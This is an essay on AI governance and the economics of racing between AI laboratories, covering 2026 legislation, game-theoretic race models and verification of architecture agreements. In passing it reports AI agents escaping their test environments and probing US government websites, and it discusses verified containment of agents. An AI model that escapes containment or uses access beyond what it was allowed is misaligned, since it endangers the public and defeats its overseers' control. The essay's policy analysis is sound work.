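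Anthropic has written a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1bn in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as something for the federal government to build on. Companies whose business depends on neural networks are unlikely to support rules that shut them out.

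California went furthest. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. In November his experts recommended state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the experts want critical incidents reported within 48 hours and the state to consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies can't choose friendly ones. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

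The state is also suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably, but attributes the attack to the company's decision to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. A court could order the company to monitor its agents better without making it build them differently.

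In Europe, a law that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, before the attack, so the postponement wasn't a response to it. The duties include keeping logs and making a system's output interpretable to the people who use it, which explicit programs can often do more easily. The delay therefore removed, for now, one of the few general rules that might have favoured them.

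None of these responses requires or rewards a different architecture. The cap on self-improvement comes closest to doing so, because it could slow the laboratories that lead in scaling. But the laboratories also hope to use AI to write and check better programs, and the same cap would apply to an AI that designs a program-based successor.

### The case for neutral law, and what it leaves open

Lawmakers usually try to write technology-neutral rules, which set what a product must achieve and not how it must work. Officials are poor at predicting which technology will do best, and the government rules on Ada and OSI show how long a wrong choice can stay in force. Companies can also lobby for a standard that only they can meet. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly prefers mandatory transparency to detailed rules, which he argues cannot keep up with changes in AI.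 Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would avoid heavy rules for now and build the government's ability to regulate later. Bullock (2026) opposes holding back frontier models until developers can prove them safe.

There are good reasons not to ban neural networks by law. An unreadable program with a million hand-written rules could be more dangerous than a small network with formally verified behaviour. Anyone who wants program-based AI for its safety should be content with a rule that requires safety directly. Most proposals for stricter laws already do this. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) sorts systems into risk tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would regulate a dangerous program as strictly as a dangerous network.

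But neutrally worded rules can still favour one technology. California's mandate mentioned only emissions, yet it favoured batteries over petrol. DO-178C requires traceability to requirements, which most explicit programs can have and most networks can't. American lenders must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, such as too much debt or too short a credit history, and honest reasons are easier to give when the decision came from a readable formula. Lenders still use networks, because other software can estimate which facts mattered most. Regulators have to decide whether such an estimate is good enough, and their strictness can matter more than the wording of the law.

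A rule that uses this effect has the best chance where a verified program already exists or could feasibly be built. The break-ins suggest one candidate, the test environments that the agents escaped from. These are ordinary software that controls what an agent can reach, and formal verification suits that kind of software well, as DARPA's quadcopter tests showed. California's experts want companies to have verified plans for containing their models, though by "verified" they seem to mean checked by an independent organisation. A legislature could go further and require a machine-checked proof that an agent under test can't open a connection its operators haven't allowed.

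Unlike a neural network acting as the guard, program-based software could meet that requirement, at least for well-defined boundaries. The requirement would apply where the main developers work and sell, so every laboratory would need verified containment, and the market for it would grow with the number of agents they train. The agents being contained would still be neural networks, and the proof would not cover faulty hardware or a careless employee.

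## What happens to those who adopt a safer approach alone?

A company or country that gives up neural networks on its own pays the full cost of switching, can lose customers to its rivals, and may still be hurt by an accident at one of them. A law requiring proven containment would apply to every laboratory in the market at once, so none would lose customers by complying.

### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes with choosing a safer system. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For an insulin pump, the tax on choosing program-based AI may be little more than the cost of writing a proof. For a general assistant, it is currently almost the whole value of the product, because nobody has built a program-based equivalent.

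Shah and colleagues want developers to measure how much performance a safer design loses on realistic tasks, in conditions close to actual use. A developer might compare an AI that reasons in a form people can read with one that doesn't, and record what the readable one gains in safety and loses in performance. Developers would then mostly work on improving the safer design's performance until the loss is small enough to ignore.

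### A game with two developers

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how much a developer can give up in sales for safety when its rival gives up none. Two developers share a market worth 100. If both use the same kind of AI, each sells 50. If only one scales neural networks, its system is more capable, so it sells 80 and the other sells 20. Each developer that scales networks also causes expected accident losses of 10 to itself and 10 to its rival.

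| | B uses program-based AI | B scales neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses program-based AI** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 10, B earns 70 |
| **A scales neural networks** | A earns 70, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by scaling networks, and the same is true for B. So both scale and earn 30 each, although they would earn 50 each if both used program-based AI. They could agree to do that, but each would then earn 20 more by breaking the agreement, or defecting.

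Suppose both are scaling neural networks and A switches alone. A's earnings fall from 30 to 10, while B's rise from 30 to 70. Each side's accident losses halve, from 20 to 10. That halving may be too optimistic, because B now serves 80% of the market instead of half. If accidents depend on how much neural AI people use, A's switch prevents only a fifth of them.

Once a lone network developer's sales, m, fall below 60, defecting to networks is no longer profitable against either type of rival. If the rival builds program-based AI, defecting earns m − 10, which is less than the 50 from cooperating. If the rival builds networks, program-based AI earns 100 − m − 10, which is more than the 30 from building networks too.

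A subsidy of more than 20 to each adopter has the same effect at the original market shares. If both developers adopt, the government pays more than 40 in total, and it has to keep paying for as long as neural networks would win 80% of sales. A charge of more than 20 on each network developer would work just as well and cost the government nothing, but only if the government can charge both developers. Liability alone wouldn't be enough. If each developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, its bill would rise from 10 to 20 and the threshold from 60 to 70, but a lone network developer would still sell 80.

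The performance lead a product needs to win 60% of sales depends on its buyers. If sales are proportional to performance, a network developer with 80% of the market has a system four times as good as its rival's, and defection stops being worthwhile when that lead falls below 1.5 times. Most buyers probably respond more strongly to differences in performance. In the model of directed technical change, with better performance treated as a lower price, a 22% lead is enough to win 60% of sales when the elasticity of substitution is 3, and a lead of less than 5% is enough when it is 10. A lone adopter can therefore bear only a tiny safety tax where buyers see its product and the network as nearly interchangeable.

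### How a race wears down safety

The game has only two choices, but developers can also cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to finish wins everything. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

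Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts safety by a tiny amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added δ to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when gain and loss are equal:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n),

or complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. More teams, or more enmity, mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then matters more and cutting corners wins fewer races.

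Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Adding teams raises the risk in every case in the table, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a lot. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely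 to win against four rivals than against one.

The effect of revealing capabilities depends on the model. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and others in which it usually lowers risk, except in a fierce race where a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners. These models are therefore a weak reason to keep laboratories' progress secret, especially as Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

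They advise directing research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. Program-based AI would qualify if developers could not get ahead by skipping the proofs. Today they can, because proofs take time and most customers don't ask for them. If verification took less time, skipping it would bring less advantage, even if programs became no more capable.

Jensen and colleagues let each developer divide its computing power between performance and safety. If X_p and X_s are the amounts it spends on each, then

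performance p = B × X_p^β, and odds of avoiding a disaster = A × X_s^α / p^θ.

A and B measure the developer's efficiency, while α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with more computing. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. The higher it is, the harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If spending on both safety and performance quadruples, and α and β are 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 4^(0.5 − 0.5θ). When θ is 1.5, odds of nine to one fall to about 6.4 to one, so the chance of disaster rises from 10% to nearly 14% despite the extra spending on safety. When θ is 0.5, the same increase in spending lowers the chance of disaster.

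In their model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, because the developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The developer may spend more of it on performance than on safety, or the subsidy may bring two rivals level so that both take less care over safety. Favouring a developer that is only slightly more careful than its competitors often raises the risk too.

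A program-based developer might avoid part of this problem, since it could not easily give up proofs for speed once a buyer required them. Its neural-network rivals could still respond to closer competition by testing less. A grant could therefore do harm if it made program-based AI a threat to the leading laboratories but not good enough to beat them. No grant described so far comes close to making it such a threat.

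All of these models are highly simplified, and most assume that a disaster hurts every competitor. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, careful developers give up some of their gains and move at normal speed, while careless ones move faster but risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains. This gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, which they lack when others bear most of the harm.

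### Does competition choose the technology?

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to the whole history of technology. He told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies, contrary to an old argument that they are free to choose. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one gains an advantage from it, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

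He uses this to explain long trends that nobody planned and some people resisted. Farming spread even though, on the evidence he cites, it probably worsened the median person's health for a very long time. If he is right, public preference for safe AI will not be enough to make program-based AI dominant while neural networks give armies and companies an advantage. He also suspects that people often exaggerate path dependence, as when they claim that electric cars or wind power could have succeeded much earlier with more investment.

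Dafoe says the argument explains broad patterns over long periods better than the details of a particular invention. Historians who study such details find dead ends, rival visions and designs that could easily have turned out differently, and he accepts that both views can be correct at their own scale. Competition could therefore make some form of highly capable AI very hard to avoid without determining whether AI agents must supply a proof before they act. The argument also applies only where rivals are strong enough to take resources from those who abstain, and a hospital regulator that excludes unverified pump software does not lose its hospitals to a foreign competitor.

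Competition may also sometimes favour verified programs because they work better. An army is at a disadvantage if an enemy can hijack its drones, and the HACMS quadcopter kept flying under attack because of its proofs. Dafoe's theory predicts that armies would copy such software if rivals started winning with it. The theory gives much less reason to expect adoption where developers must pay for proofs that benefit the public.

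### Sectors and large markets

The incentives change if some customers insist on assurance. Suppose buyers who account for 20 of the 100 will accept only a proof, which neural networks can't supply. If both developers scale networks, nobody serves those buyers, so each developer sells 40 and earns 20. A developer that switches sells 20 to them and 16 to everyone else, and earns 26. Its rival keeps the other 64 and earns 54, which is more than the 50 it would earn by switching too. So one developer adopts program-based AI without any subsidy, and the other keeps scaling networks.

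In the same calculation, both developers scale networks if buyers who insist on proofs make up less than about 15% of the market, and both switch to program-based AI if those buyers make up more than 25%. These thresholds depend on the invented numbers, and a real company can sell a verified pump controller to hospitals and a neural-network assistant to everyone else. Demand for assurance can therefore establish program-based AI in one sector without changing the rest of the market.

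Jensen and colleagues suggest that the safety tax might disappear for driverless cars, because few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and safe. This is evidence that customers would reward safety, but not necessarily that they would reward explicit programs. A driverless car has to recognise pedestrians, and its maker will use a neural network for that whether or not customers demand safety.

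A large market can also spread its rules abroad. Some companies follow European Union rules worldwide because making a separate version for Europe would cost more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Suppose a region with 40% of world sales banned neural networks, and the gain from defecting was proportional to sales. That gain would fall from 20 to 12, and a developer would still sell a neural version elsewhere if maintaining a second version cost less than 12. Aircraft certification rules have such a wide effect because manufacturers can't cheaply design a separate aeroplane for Europe. AI companies can offer different models in different countries by changing a setting on a server, so a European rule on AI architecture would probably spread less far than one on aircraft.

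### When one country can be enough

The most hopeful result comes from climate economics. Acemoglu and colleagues added a second country to their model of clean and dirty technology and found that regulation in the leading country alone may avert a disaster if the clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes.

In this version the North invents and the South copies. A Southern scientist who copies a machine gets the North's current version, so the more advanced the North's clean technology is, the more the scientist earns by copying it. If clean and dirty machines are equally easy to copy, then

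return to copying clean ÷ return to copying dirty = (C_S/D_S)^(−φ−1) × C_N/D_N.

C and D are the productivities of clean and dirty machines, the subscripts stand for South and North, and φ is (1 − α)(1 − ε) as before. With α at 1/3 and ε at 3, the exponent is 1/3. If clean machines in the South are a tenth as productive as dirty ones, the first factor is about 0.46. Southern scientists therefore switch once the North's clean machines are about 2.2 times as productive as its dirty ones. The North can reach that ratio by paying its own researchers, and the South then follows without any policy of its own. For the South's use of dirty inputs to stop growing as well, ε must be at least 1.5.

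Trade can undo this. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change in a North-South Model* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Hemous, 2013) shows that a carbon tax in the North gives the South an advantage in dirty production. If the South's clean technology is far enough behind, it may then specialise completely in dirty goods. Nobody there would have a use for clean machines or copy them, however good the Northern ones became. A policy that would have prevented a disaster without trade then fails. A later version of the paper calls the conditions for acting alone restrictive: the inputs must be substitutable in both countries, the countries must not trade, and the South must imitate the North. In related work, Hemous finds that a carbon tax in one country generally can't make growth sustainable, even when knowledge crosses borders. He gets better results by combining temporary research subsidies with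 a temporary tariff.

AI meets these conditions poorly. Companies can buy a model's answers from abroad over the internet, so trade is very easy unless governments block it. A region that made neural networks expensive would therefore encourage other regions to specialise in them. Its main rivals also do much more than imitate. China has its own frontier developers, whose researchers could keep improving neural networks after American researchers had stopped. In the model, by contrast, dirty technology stops improving once the North abandons it.

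Developers also have no commercial reason to copy program-based AI until it overtakes neural networks, and nobody knows how to make it do that for general assistants. Finally, the climate model allows some pollution to continue while the South catches up, provided the environment starts in good enough condition. But if one neural network could cause a catastrophe, it might do so long before its developer had a reason to switch.

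The result is more useful for narrow tools. If one country paid for verified networking software and published it, companies elsewhere could copy it at almost no cost, and would have good reason to if it worked as well as the software they already had. Acemoglu, Aghion and Hemous likewise conclude that the North should develop clean technology and help it spread. For AI, this is a stronger argument for publishing the tools than for taxing neural networks in one country.

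### What laboratories and governments did in 2026

The race models gained some support in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

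That condition closely matches a result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic did not go nearly that far, but it did make its most demanding promise depend on what its rivals were doing, as the theory predicts. However, a company that simply wants to grow may also say that competition leaves it no choice.

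OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern less well. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents had probed American government websites, although no rival had agreed to stop. OpenAI most likely paused because it would have suffered much of the harm from another incident, as careless developers do in *To regulate or not*. A temporary pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than switching permanently to a weaker technology.

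The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Laboratories would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate how fast it develops AI, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Both companies were therefore willing to act without a wider agreement on the step that loses them little market share, but left the pace of development to an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

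Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such an agreement might matter. Three laboratories compete to develop AI that surpasses human experts. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the market. The gain from one more month of delay is the amount by which it cuts the total hazard. A competing laboratory accepts that month only if the cut is at least

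N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the contest rewards speed, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's calibration, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule bound all three laboratories, a cut of 0.25% would be enough, because none of them could use the month to get ahead.

The laboratories then take 18 months when they compete and 69 months under a common rule, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. When only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. A voluntary pledge by all the laboratories wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up.

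These figures describe a scenario and are not predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also can't show how fiercely real laboratories compete, because Gan set the strength of competition so that competing laboratories would spend half their computing on capability research. The difference in risk between one laboratory holding back alone and laboratories following a common rule is more informative than the size of either risk.

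Gan applies the same model to the White House accord, which covers audits and controls but not speed, and finds that the accord would not slow the race. Better audits could still make the race safer. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the laboratories did not respond to the extra safety by developing faster.

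*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research, contrary to the view that a careful leader could use its advantage to make AI safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before the next one replaces it. In Gan's model, a year of normal safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. This is a good argument for slowing everyone down, but a weaker one for a developer slowing down alone, since its rivals' next models would still arrive on schedule.

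An agreement that binds everyone would have to include China. In September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These could help the two governments respond to an accident, but they don't limit what either country builds.

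Amodei's proposals and the dialogue all concern how fast AI develops or who oversees it, and none calls for building a different kind of AI. The companies may prefer this, because their investments would keep their value if development slowed but might not if the technology changed. Another, practical reason is that governments and laboratories have some idea how to check how fast AI is being developed, but much less idea how to check which architecture it uses.

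### Checking an agreement on architecture

Inspectors could monitor the pace of development by counting chips, metering electricity and reading records of training runs. None of these methods would distinguish a neural network from a large computer search for readable programs, which might run in the same data centre. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look at the software itself.

They would then need a definition that a developer couldn't evade. A neural network is already a program in a trivial sense, because anyone can print its weights as a long list of multiplications and additions. Banning some forms of code would lead developers to rewrite networks in other forms. A better test would be whether the system comes with a proof that it meets a specification. But the two sides would have to agree on the specification, and nobody has written one for a general assistant.

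Proofs are useful between rivals because each side can run its own checker instead of trusting whoever wrote the proof. This is partly why ARIA's 2024 plan made its tools open source. But the checker needs access to the program, and neither an army nor a company would happily give its best software to a competitor. Inspectors also have to confirm that the program they checked is the one running on the machines. They can compare digital fingerprints of the two, but somebody has to take the fingerprint from the machine itself. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips, which would run only proved code, might solve that problem if rival governments trusted the manufacturer.

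Finding an undeclared neural network would be harder still. Training a very large one takes a data centre that satellites can see, but a finished network can run on far fewer chips and be hidden among ordinary computing. An agreement that allowed networks for research but banned them in products would make concealment even easier, because every party would legally own networks it had promised not to use in products. Most work on checked output now creates this situation, because it requires networks that write programs.

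The game gives a rough estimate of how often inspectors would have to catch defectors. Defecting from an agreement gains a developer 20, so to deter it, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty must be more than 20. If inspectors catch one defector in four, the penalty must be more than 80, which is the defector's total sales.

Nobody can fine a great power in that way. The other side can only threaten to go back to neural networks itself, which would reduce the cheat's earnings from 50 to 30 a year. If each side values a year's earnings at 90% of the previous year's, the threat deters cheating as long as discovery takes no more than six years, because the later losses outweigh the early gains. This assumes the honest side can return to an equal share of the market after six years of falling behind. If the cheat's lead has become permanent by then, the threat would not deter cheating,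 and inspectors would have to find the hidden network before it made much difference.
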